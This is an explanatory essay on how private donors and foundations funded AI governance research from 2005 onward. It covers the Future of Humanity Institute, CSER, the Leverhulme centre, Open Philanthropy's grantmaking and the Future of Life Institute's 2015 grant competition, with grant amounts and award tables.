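# Philanthropic funding that built AI governance research

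## What AI governance research is and how grants reach it

AI governance research is the study of the norms, laws, policies and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. It uses methods from political science, law, economics, philosophy and computer science. From 2005 onward, private donors and foundations paid for most of the institutes, grants and careers that made it a field. The field is still young. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for newcomers, described scholarly attention to the subject as "negligible". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, had joined Oxford in 2017 to start a research group on it.

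Dafoe (2022), in *AI Governance*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the agenda, uses "governance" to include behaviour, norms and institutions that arise anywhere in society, not only in government. The term would cover a treaty on autonomous weapons as well as a 2020 rule at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that required authors to state the possible social effects of their papers. Dafoe's group, by then the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), studied how that rule worked.

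### Research, practice and technical safety

GovAI did both AI governance research and AI governance practice in 2020. Its researchers published a survey of 2,000 Americans' attitudes to AI and its governance, which is research. They also sent the European Commission recommendations on the European Union's AI strategy, which is practice, a term that covers advice, advocacy, training and implementation. Luke Muehlhauser, who made grants at Open Philanthropy, the most prominent organization in this history, distinguished the two by purpose in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* in December 2020. Research should improve understanding of how to govern AI well, and practice should raise the odds that companies and governments act on good ideas.

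Governance research examines the setting in which engineers build AI systems, including their incentives and the rules they work under, while technical safety research concerns how they build the systems themselves. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, for instance, does technical research on how to control the behaviour of advanced AI systems and align it with human values.

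Funders' accounts do not divide neatly along these lines. Many of Open Philanthropy's grants, as Muehlhauser noted, supported a mixture of work by one recipient, so any total for "AI governance" depends on what one chooses to count. According to the literature review *Advanced AI Governance*, the research community's own members, as well as outsiders, lack clarity about what its research programmes are.

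### Three groups of funders

Catastrophic-risk funders want above all to reduce the chance of very large-scale harm from advanced AI. The best known are Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer. They start by asking what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely from what Open Philanthropy calls transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Grant recipients need not share this concern. Muehlhauser was willing to fund work on immediate problems by people with no interest in transformative AI, if the work had a decent chance of helping later.

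Public-interest foundations, including Knight, Omidyar, MacArthur and Ford, started with systems already in use, such as software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a prison sentence. They asked whom these systems treat unfairly and who is accountable for it. They fund work on fairness, accountability, rights and democratic control of technology, and many of them came to AI from older programmes on journalism, civil rights or the internet.

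National-security funders asked how AI affects rivalry between great powers and what officials need to know about it. Their AI grants typically go to Washington research centres and established think tanks such as RAND. Private foundations had funded security research before. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force whose report on the Soviet nuclear arsenal, by Muehlhauser's account, helped persuade Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar to write the law under which the United States paid to dismantle thousands of warheads.

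These labels describe aims, and one funder can have several. MacArthur appears both in the history of nuclear funding and among the public-interest foundations. Open Philanthropy's grants for security research came from its programme on catastrophic risk. Some scholars see a conflict between AI ethics and work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss). Dafoe thinks this framing is often misplaced, because the research and policy work needed for different risks overlaps a good deal. That may be right about the research, but a foundation with a fixed budget still has to decide how to split its money between the two, and Dafoe's own centre depended on one side for support.

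### From donor to researcher

Donors usually give to a foundation or a donor-advised fund rather than directly to researchers. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity; the donor can recommend grants from it, but the charity legally controls the money. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page describes the typical arrangement. The money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate possible recipients and recommend grants to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation, has no employees and relies largely on the same staff. An "Open Philanthropy grant" is therefore often paid by another organization on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

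Another organisation may stand between the funder and the people who do the work. In regranting, a second body chooses who receives a donor's money, pays them, or does both. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the channels for Tallinn's giving, assesses applicants and recommends who should get grants. A fiscal sponsor's role is more administrative. The National Network of Fiscal Sponsors' *Guidelines for Pre-Approved Grant Relationship Fiscal Sponsorship* define a fiscal sponsor as a nonprofit that administers and oversees another group's activities and takes on limited legal and financial responsibility for them.

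Funders use sponsors mostly because of tax law. An American private foundation that gives directly to a group without charitable status must make a formal inquiry beforehand, sign a written agreement, collect reports and disclose more on its tax return. It avoids these requirements if it gives to a public charity that sponsors the group. But according to the Council on Foundations' *FAQ* on the subject, the sponsor must check that the project is charitable and exercise discretion and control over the funds. If it merely passes the money along, the tax authorities will treat the grant as one made directly to the group.

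The final recipient of a grant is a nonprofit or a university. The difference matters because a research centre inside a university usually has no legal existence of its own. Kramer explained in *Letter from President Larry Kramer* (2014) that when the Hewlett Foundation, a large Californian grantmaker, makes an unrestricted grant to a centre at Stanford, the grant is legally to Stanford, although everyone involved treats it as the centre's to spend. The centre must also follow the university's rules on hiring and purchasing.

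Those rules can delay grants. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls a joke unit of effort at the institute, the Oxford research group that housed GovAI until 2021. One "Oxford" was the effort of reading and writing 308 emails, the number needed to get one small grant released into the institute's account after the funder and university had both approved it. Sandberg was a senior researcher there and does not claim to be neutral about the faculty's administrators. Still, much of a £13.3 million award from Open Philanthropy in 2018 went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring.

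The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that works alongside universities, opened in 2017 to give free administrative help to researchers working on existential risk. *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, a 2022 post by its director under the name sawyer, gives examples such as paying for a monthly software subscription or an overseas contractor, or finding a research assistant for a month at two days' notice. According to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* entry, BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, part of it for collaborations with other organisations.

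### What each kind of grant leaves to the recipient

A grant's terms determine how much freedom the recipient has. In an essay from about 2002, Paul Brest, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, placed types of grants on a spectrum. At one end is general support, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Some general support comes with no conditions. Brest preferred a negotiated kind, in which the funder and recipient first agree on a plan, the results they hope for and how to judge progress, and the recipient then runs its own affairs.

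A project grant pays for specified work. Sometimes researchers design the work and then look for a funder. They keep their question and method but cannot easily move the money if something more urgent comes up. In other cases, the funder designs the work and looks for organisations to carry it out, sometimes through a request for proposals, which is a public notice that describes the work and invites bids. Applicants then choose how to answer the funder's question. Brest compared the funder in this position to an architect and general contractor, and the recipients to subcontractors.

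AI governance funding includes both project grants and discretionary grants. Open Philanthropy (2024) recommended a $713,000 project grant to BERI for risk-management frameworks and an analysis of AI standards. It also gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at the discretion of RAND's president, Jason Matheny, who put the money into a technology policy training programme and a research fund.

Grants also vary in length, whether or not their use is restricted. A multi-year grant lets the recipient offer stable jobs and start work that will take more than a year. After its 2020 support for GovAI, for example, Open Philanthropy recommended $2,537,600 over two years for governance research and a pipeline of new researchers. BERI (2017) described the difficulty of operating without this security in its first year, when it told Open Philanthropy that it could hardly run an organisation that relied mostly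 on people's time if it couldn't promise them a year's work.

Project grants seldom cover their share of rent, accounting and other overheads. Brest estimated that each project dollar required from 25 cents to more than a dollar of unrestricted money from elsewhere, so an institute funded by project grants depends on general support from other donors. General support also allows more activities under American tax rules. A foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but a nonprofit may use general support for a limited amount of it, which gives a research group more room to move from research into practice.

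Funders sometimes give project grants instead of general support, partly because they cannot yet tell which organisations are good. Kramer described new strategies at Hewlett as starting with short, small project grants while staff saw how different organisations performed, then moving to longer and less restricted ones as they learned. (A later section compares rival theories of how much a funder should plan in advance.) General support was never the norm among foundations at large. By Brest's figures, it made up 16 percent of large foundations' grant budgets in 1994 and 11 percent in 2001. Candid, which collects data on philanthropy, put the median foundation's share at 32 percent of grant dollars in 2022, but foundations define the term differently, and the two sets of figures cannot be read as a trend.

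### One grant, step by step

In May 2020 Open Philanthropy recommended a $450,000 grant to GovAI. Open Philanthropy's main donors were Tuna and Moskovitz, whose foundation, Good Ventures, lists the grant in its public records as *Centre for the Governance of AI*. The money probably went through the donor-advised fund, the usual route, though the record does not identify the account.

Open Philanthropy set the size of the grant by aggregating the judgements of committee members who reviewed GovAI's proposal. It used this committee for grants connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

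The money then went to BERI rather than directly to Oxford. GovAI was still part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and *EA Organization Updates* (2020) listed that institute among BERI's active collaborators in July. It is unclear whether BERI was a fiscal sponsor in the strict sense, because the grant pages use only the word "via". But BERI's 2017 proposal had listed grants for visiting researchers among the services it hoped to offer, and according to Sandberg, the Oxford faculty began to freeze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020. BERI had also received $150,000 in general support on Open Philanthropy's recommendation in January 2020.

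GovAI received the money as general support, with a stated plan to host two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher. This looks close to the negotiated kind of general support that Brest describes. GovAI's report for the year lists two new visiting senior researchers, the political scientists Joslyn Barnhart and Robert Trager. The report does not connect them with this grant, but they fit the grant's description.

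### Why the field leans on private money

Sandberg observes that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. The Future of Humanity Institute began with none of these. Fifteen years later GovAI was in a similar position, as a group working on politics, law and economics inside a philosophy faculty. It also had no journal of its own. Of the 13 items GovAI listed as its major reports and academic publications for 2020, six went to a single computing conference on AI, ethics and society. The rest were spread across a security studies journal, a machine-learning journal, a book and working papers. Publishing this way is risky for a young scholar who needs a permanent post in a political science department.

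Public money was scarce. The European Research Council was among the funders GovAI thanked in 2020, and it had earlier given the Future of Humanity Institute €2 million to study decisions under extreme uncertainty. But public grants tended to specify a topic. The European Union funded the institute's first major project, on the ethics of human enhancement, from 2006 to 2008, and the staff produced the promised papers while trying to protect time for the questions they cared about more.

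AI governance research also has no obvious customer. The harms that most concerned Dafoe fall on people other than those who cause them, across borders and generations, so no single firm has much reason to pay for their study. AI companies have a direct interest in the subject, but they are awkward clients for research into how others should restrain them. The Future of Humanity Institute found one commercial backer in another industry, the reinsurer Amlin, which paid £0.9 million between 2013 and 2016 for work on whether insurers' shared catastrophe models created a risk to the whole market. Sandberg thought the work was useful but not a natural fit, and the institute eventually handed it over to another Oxford group.

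## The first institutes and their donors, 2005 to 2016

### James Martin's gift to Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute began with money from a donor whose interests went well beyond AI. In June 2005 James Martin, who had made a fortune by lecturing, writing and consulting on information technology, gave Oxford £60 million to set up a school for research on the problems of the century ahead. Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) reported that Martin had studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s and thought university researchers had become too specialised. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* reported that the school would have about £3 million a year to spend from the endowment. The issues it listed for study included climate change, ageing, inequality and epidemics, but not AI.

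Nick Bostrom, a young philosopher at the university, hoped some of the money could fund work on existential risk and on human enhancement, the use of technology to improve people's abilities. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, and made a case to the university's development office. According to institute legend, Bostrom won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom can no longer recall which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point. Ough puts Martin's whole gift at more than £70 million, the largest Oxford had then received, and says the institute's first grant was enough to fund a few people for three years.

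By Sandberg's figures, that first grant and its extensions came to £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. That is roughly £200,000 a year, or about 7 percent of the income Oxford expected from the endowment. The institute had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Martin took a close interest in their work and spoke up for them on visits to Oxford. The school gave them an unusually open brief to look out for long-term issues that cut across the more specific topics of its other institutes, but it wanted the research to have some practical use. Ian Goldin, who ran the school, expected researchers to be able to answer the question "so what?", and the school supported policy outreach when they could.

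These terms were generous, but there was not enough money to live on. The institute took on the European Union's project on the ethics of enhancement, and its members felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise as academic work. They wrote 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007 and had another 32 in preparation. Sandberg reproduces an online comment from someone at the institute who blamed its scattered topics on a lack of unrestricted money. The commenter said that staff had to seek academic grants instead and do the less relevant work that came with them, and feared that private donors would then hold that work against the institute.

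The Martin School provided a second round of money in 2011, through a programme on the social effects of future technologies. This came to £1.2 million between 2012 and 2014, and a private donor added £225,000. Other individuals gave modest sums, and private donations outside the Martin School totalled £760,000 before 2016. Sandberg divides the institute's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60 percent from the Martin School, 20 percent from the reinsurer Amlin and 20 percent from private donors. These shares add up to 100 percent without the European Union's grant, so they can't describe the whole budget. The funding they cover totals a little over £4 million in about a decade, roughly a third of what Open Philanthropy awarded the institute in 2018 alone.

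AI became a main subject of the institute's research, though no donor had assigned it. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014), about machines that far surpass human intelligence. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011 and hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. A grant for a narrower purpose would have made this shift harder.

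Some of the work from these years would now count as AI governance research, though nobody had yet drawn its questions together into a named research programme. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, modelled a winner-takes-all race to build a powerful AI, in which each team has a reason to take less care over safety so that it can go faster. Other researchers surveyed experts on when human-level AI might arrive and found little consensus. Under the Martin School's technology programme, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne devised a new way to analyse which jobs machines could take over, and produced the widely quoted estimate that 47 percent of jobs may be at risk. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord wrote about managing existential risk from new technologies for the 2014 annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser.

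### Tallinn's seed money at Cambridge

The second institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), grew out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price was on his way to a conference dinner and shared the taxi with Jaan Tallinn, who said he spent much of his time trying to persuade people to worry about AI. *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015) describes how Price later introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, at Cambridge, where the three agreed to found CSER. Its website went up in June 2012. When the University of Cambridge announced the centre that November, the founders said they hoped a great scientific university would give the subject academic respectability.

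Tallinn came to the subject through the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of AI. His first gift was a $5,000 cheque to the Californian nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. By 2018 he had given that organisation more than $600,000 and the Future of Humanity Institute more than $310,000, according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*. The article describes how he methodically spread his money over 11 organisations, each with a different approach to AI safety, in the hope that one might work. He initially gave CSER close to $200,000.

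That sum could not pay for a research programme. It went on lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time to apply for grants. Part of it paid for some of the time of Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Future of Humanity Institute who became CSER's executive director. In January 2013 the two institutes applied together to the European Research Council for a five-year project, *A New Science of Existential Risk*. Reviewers ranked the proposal highly, but it failed in the final round.

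CSER then announced gifts from two more donors, without giving the amounts. Matt Wage worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruism movement, and Victoria Elenowitz was managing director of a New York fund that invests in young companies. Their money kept the centre going for another year of much the same activities, including more grant-writing.

Tallinn's reputation probably helped CSER as much as his money did. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), he recalled that Price had heard the arguments about existential risk many times but began to take them seriously only when someone with a practical reputation in software did. Price used reputation to persuade others in the same way. He told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with very respected people, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of flakiness.

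Respectability alone did not bring in money. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained to Hebden about the misconception that a university will simply fund a centre with famous people attached. In April 2015 CSER was still a network with no research team, but it had raised enough from grants and individuals for three postdoctoral researchers. The first started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, more than three years after its website launched.

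The first large grant began the following month. Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded $2,744,668 for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, a project that Price directed from October 2015 to September 2018. The researchers planned to start with a rough model of what studying and managing such risks would require, put parts of it into practice and learn from the results. They promised best practices for reducing risk as well as scientific papers. They included AI alongside biotechnology because they reasoned that new technologies might give very few people the power to do catastrophic harm, and that AI might take that power out of human control altogether. Their hypothesis, according to CSER's *Managing Extreme Technological Risks*, was that studying all these risks in one centre with strong links to technologists and policymakers would produce new insights. The foundation later supported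 a successor project and called the first one a successful pilot. By then it gave the malicious use of AI, rather than loss of control over it, as an example of these risks.

CSER's governance questions were wider than Tallinn's own interest. Rees had brought in synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering from the start. One early seminar was about experiments that had made a bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, multiplied the small chance of an accidental release by the deaths a pandemic could cause, and concluded that a year of such work in one laboratory was equivalent to at least 2,000 deaths. Derek Smith, a co-author of one of the studies, replied that the knowledge was essential for deciding how to prepare for a natural pandemic. This is a dispute about who should be allowed to do dangerous research and on what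 evidence, and Price's stated goal for the centre was a "manual" for handling risks of that sort. Work on AI policy came later. In summer 2015 the two institutes won a joint £1 million from a programme funded by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, as the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reported. That December, CSER was planning to hire its first postdoctoral researcher on AI policy the next spring.

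### The Leverhulme competition

The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity funded by the legacy of the soap manufacturer William Lever, had no special interest in AI. In December 2014 it announced a competition for new research centres, each to receive up to £10 million over ten years. In its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the trust asked for "disruptive" thinking that could transform understanding of a topic important to society. It expected each centre to draw on several disciplines and said it was willing to support curiosity-driven and somewhat riskier research.

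Each university could lead only one bid, so much of the selection happened before the trust saw any proposals. In *Picking Winners* (2015), a research officer at a British university describes the contest there. Academics had a month and a half to submit a three-page outline for a centre that was realistic but had no equivalent anywhere in the world. When one applicant asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the officer telephoned the trust, whose staff were puzzled by the question. Ten groups submitted outlines, and a panel from across the faculties had to choose one, although the proposals had almost nothing in common.

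The trust picked four winners: the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge and centres for forensic science at Dundee, materials design at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). CSER had developed the Cambridge proposal with the university's humanities research centre, but the new centre would stand alone, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

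Cambridge was the hub, and three other universities were "spokes". Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, named the people in charge: Price and the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani at Cambridge, Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. They expected to create about ten postdoctoral posts there and elsewhere. Neither Cambridge nor Oxford announced how the partners would divide the £10 million. Bostrom said in the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) that the money would let Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute significantly expand its research.

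A grant like this also costs the host university money. Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* gives the rules for the trust's second competition. At least three-quarters of the money had to go to research staff, the university had to provide offices and cover overheads, and the trust would review progress partway through. The trust did not normally give a second grant to continue the work. If the first competition had similar terms, Cambridge was itself paying for part of the new centre.

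### Quick gifts and long grants

Martin made his gift in June 2005, and the money reached researchers quickly. Ough reports that Sandberg had an interview in Oxford in July and a desk at the institute the following January. The Leverhulme Trust made its award a year after its announcement, and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected most of the research posts to begin only in April 2017, 28 months after the competition opened.

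Tallinn also gave quickly, but his gift was too small for CSER to hire researchers. It mainly gave the centre time to raise larger sums. This worked very well, as the people it helped to support went on to secure the Templeton grant and develop the bid that won £10 million. The seed money wasn't the only reason for this success. Price and Rees brought their own standing and Cambridge's, and 2015 was a good year to seek money to study AI, after the success of *Superintelligence* and Musk's public support.

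A ten-year grant gave the Leverhulme centre security that neither technology donor had provided. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought one of the most important things about the centre was that talented people could now expect to make a lasting career in the subject. At Oxford, Sandberg saw some merit in short contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute hired people for two or three years at a time and extended the contracts of perhaps 30 percent of them, which allowed it to take a chance on unusual candidates. That is a sensible way to run a small institute with an odd agenda, but it might not suit researchers who need a steady income to support a family or pay a mortgage.

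Private donors also cared less about conventional academic output. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said the philosophy faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was ideas that could improve the world. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that this mismatch widened as the institute attracted money with fewer obligations. The freedom helped researchers who wanted to change subject, as Bostrom's group had done, but left them with less in common with the faculty that employed them.

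The Leverhulme Trust's influence on the breadth of the Cambridge centre's programme is harder to judge. The centre set out to study the short-term questions of lethal autonomous weapons, drones and the responsible development of technology, as well as the long-term problems that would follow if machines came to exceed human intelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that this remit was broader than CSER's work on catastrophic AI risk and superintelligence. The trust had asked for a mix of disciplines and for a centre unlike any other. A proposal about catastrophic AI risk alone would have had trouble meeting the second condition, because the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER were already at work. But the trust's call did not require short-term questions, and its summary of the winning bid mentioned only the long-term impacts of AI. The applicants most likely chose the mixture themselves,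 partly because it suited a funder that wanted breadth.

CSER also covered a broad range of subjects, even though its first donor was Tallinn, a technology donor rather than a charitable trust. He had accepted that breadth for tactical reasons. He told Popular Science that the centre's other subjects were "gateway drugs" and that people would come for climate change and stay for superintelligence. At a conference dinner in Cambridge, he told another guest that he was not interested in near-term risks. Terah Lyons, who led the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil-society groups, thought that neglecting near-term problems such as biased algorithms could produce a world nobody wanted to live in. She added that some of these problems were early versions of ones that superintelligent AI might pose. The Leverhulme grant could pay for work on both kinds of problem, whereas a centre that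 relied on Tallinn alone would have had to justify near-term work by showing that it served his long-term goal.

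## The Future of Life Institute's grant programme of 2015

Before 2015, people who wanted to study the risks of advanced AI mostly needed a donor who knew them or a place at one of a few institutes. That year the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, ran the first open competition for such research. The institute had existed only since 2014. Its president was Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, Tallinn was one of its founders, and volunteers did most of its work. (In 2021 it would receive a far larger gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency.)

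### From Puerto Rico to the call for proposals

The competition grew out of a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, which Tallinn paid for. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the event brought together AI researchers from universities and companies and experts in economics, law and ethics, and excluded journalists. One session was about who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm. The organisers remarked that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads, carmakers could expect 16,000 lawsuits rather than thanks. Musk spoke alongside Bostrom and Tallinn in a session on whether AI might rapidly improve itself far beyond human abilities.

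The conference produced a list of research priorities and an open letter calling for work to make AI "robust and beneficial". Research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed the letter, along with the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company. Musk then pledged $10 million. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". On 15 January, before anyone had applied, CSER (2015), which Musk advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical research. Governance research would be funded from the rest, which was for fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

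The call for proposals followed within the month. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) offered about $6 million of Musk's gift for work lasting up to three years. Project grants would be roughly $100,000 to $500,000 each. Centre grants, of up to $1.5 million, were only for AI policy and forecasting. A centre would have to identify policies worth studying, choose criteria for judging them, such as whether anyone could verify compliance, and determine which policies best met those criteria. The institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, 20 percent on policy, 15 percent on law, ethics and economics together, and 15 percent on education.

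The programme excluded research to make AI more capable. The institute prioritised work that would still be useful if AI greatly exceeded its abilities at the time, though a near-term problem could qualify if solving it was a likely first step towards such work. It also wanted research that other funders would not fund, and warned that good candidates for its grants would generally be poor candidates for National Science Foundation funding.

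### Almost 300 applications

Applicants had until 1 March to send a summary of a few hundred words and a draft budget. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), they requested a total of $105 million, more than 17 times the amount available. A panel chose which applicants could submit full proposals, due on 17 May. Outside experts reviewed these, and the panel met in late June to decide the awards. On 1 July, less than six months after the conference, Tegmark (2015) announced the 37 winning teams, about one in eight applicants, in *And the winners are…*.

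Anyone at a university or nonprofit could apply, but many winners already had ties to the institute. Thirteen of the 37 project leaders appear in the conference photograph. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because the conference had gathered people already interested in the subject. Open Philanthropy, which saw the proposals and the panel's written reports, thought the panel had judged on quality, without unduly favouring mainstream academics or established AI safety researchers.

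### Why Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000

Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, had made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and this was its first grant on the subject. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, had been in Puerto Rico. He read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. In May, Open Philanthropy told the institute to expect at least $1 million. After attending the panel's final meeting, it settled on $1,186,000, enough to fund every proposal the panel had placed among the strongest.

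The terms of Musk's gift created a second gap, because the institute had to spend $2 million a year for three years. If it funded a one-year project from the first year's money, it would have nothing to spend the matching part of the second and third years' money on. Open Philanthropy could use its grant to pay for short projects, and its staff also persuaded many applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period.

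Besides funding more research, Open Philanthropy wanted to keep talented academics interested in AI safety, since it thought they might lose interest if their first proposals failed. It also believed that nobody could yet tell which lines of research would matter, so it hoped that people from many backgrounds would try different approaches. It planned to follow their annual reports and publish its impressions. Contributing also gave it a closer view of the grant competition, and in its later review it cited the chance to take part in the selection as a major reason for considering a contribution.

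That position was awkward for both sides, because the institute was asking Open Philanthropy for money while supplying much of the information it needed to decide. The institute overestimated how many first-round proposals were very strong. Finalists complained that the institute, on its reviewers' advice, had told them requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, although the call for proposals had named that figure as the approximate minimum. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than that. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was partly responsible. It thought this might also help explain why deep learning, the method behind most later progress in AI, was somewhat under-represented.

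GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition while working at the Future of Humanity Institute, was a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision to fund it. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which submitted two proposals. Informed judges without such ties would have been hard to find in so small a field, but the ties make Open Philanthropy's praise for the selection less independent than it sounds.

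### What the 37 awards paid for

The awards in the Future of Life Institute's published list add up to $6,704,830, a little less than the $7.1 million total given in the same report. Eleven of the awards were for work on law, policy, economics, ethics or strategy.

| Project leader | Host | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Oxford | Strategic AI research centre | $1,500,000 |
| Michael Wellman | Michigan | AI threats to the financial system | $200,000 |
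| Wendell Wallach | Yale | Responsible development of autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff | Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Michael Wooldridge | Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | $125,000 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism | Priorities in AI safety | $119,670 |
| Peter Asaro | The New School | Liability for autonomous agents | $116,974 |
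| Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Paths to superintelligence | $100,000 |
| Michael Webb | Stanford | The transition to an AI economy | $76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi | Rice | A summit on the future of work | $69,000 |
| Katja Grace | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Forecasts of AI progress | $49,310 |
| **Total** | | | **$2,673,190** |

These 11 awards make up 40 percent of the money on the list, slightly more than the 35 percent the call had led applicants to expect for these subjects. The figure depends on debatable choices about which projects to count. It falls to 37 percent without Wellman's project and rises to 50 percent with three projects that tried to build ethical principles into software. Those three are about how to design AI systems rather than how society should govern them. More than half of the governance money went to one centre. The other ten awards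 averaged about $117,000, while the 24 technical projects averaged about $160,000.

Asaro asked who should be liable when an autonomous system breaks the law or causes harm that its makers could not have predicted. The system is not a legal person, so a court cannot simply hold it responsible. Asaro planned to separate three ideas that people often confuse: causing a harm, being legally answerable for it and being morally to blame. He would then survey existing liability law and write a book with recommendations for regulators. His main examples were familiar, such as self-driving cars and automated shopping assistants, but in the abstract he also mentioned systems that "supersede current capabilities", a phrase from the call.

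Baum wanted to know how people might build an AI much smarter than humans, and where someone could intervene to make the result safer. Baum's team would use fault trees, a method from engineering risk analysis that starts with an outcome, such as a catastrophe, and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. The team would estimate how likely each event was, then calculate how much the odds would change if, for example, a government required researchers to build in safety measures.

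Cotton-Barratt asked what the AI safety community should fund. If superintelligent AI is many years away and will not resemble current systems, it may be better to build up the field than to work on today's designs. But later researchers, who will probably be more numerous, can still work on distant problems, whereas work on near ones must happen now. People are also better at answering near-term questions. With Musk's money, the project would quantify these considerations, including the probability of each possible arrival date, and advise donors like him on how to divide the effort.

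Small awards paid for little research time. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reported that the $49,310 and a further $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The researcher's project included studying whether AI progress was likely to come in sudden jumps.

### The strategic AI research centre

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes jointly received the only centre grant, for the largest amount the call allowed. Their proposal, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, was to develop policies for governments and industry leaders to adopt as AI came to exceed human abilities in most areas. They compared AI to nuclear fission, where policy had often come after the technology was in use. Safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place,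 so researchers would have to start work on them before anyone could build such a system.

*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) lists the first results. Bostrom wrote about the strategic effects of openness in AI development, and Toby Ord drafted a comparison between AI and the making of the atomic bomb. A technical paper by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, on AI systems that people can safely interrupt, attracted the most press attention. Participants at a workshop in May 2016 discussed, among other topics, whether countries might develop advanced AI jointly, as they had the International Space Station.

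The centre's most lasting product was Dafoe's Governance of AI Program at Oxford, which followed in 2017 and later became GovAI. By 2016 Carrick Flynn was already working with Dafoe, then at Yale, to set up a group on the global politics of AI. Kumar's profile, which was still being expanded in 2018, calls the program the main research programme to have evolved from the centre. It also quotes one of the program's researchers, Jade Leung, who said the team did not yet have sufficiently robust and concrete near-term policy recommendations. The proposal had promised to formulate and test policies, but the staff found that they first had to identify the questions.

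### Open Philanthropy's verdict

Open Philanthropy reviewed the grant after the projects had run for a year and a half. The Future of Life Institute reported that the recipients had by then produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. These figures show that the researchers were active, but they are a weak measure of what the competition added, especially as the workshop count includes workshops that other people organised.

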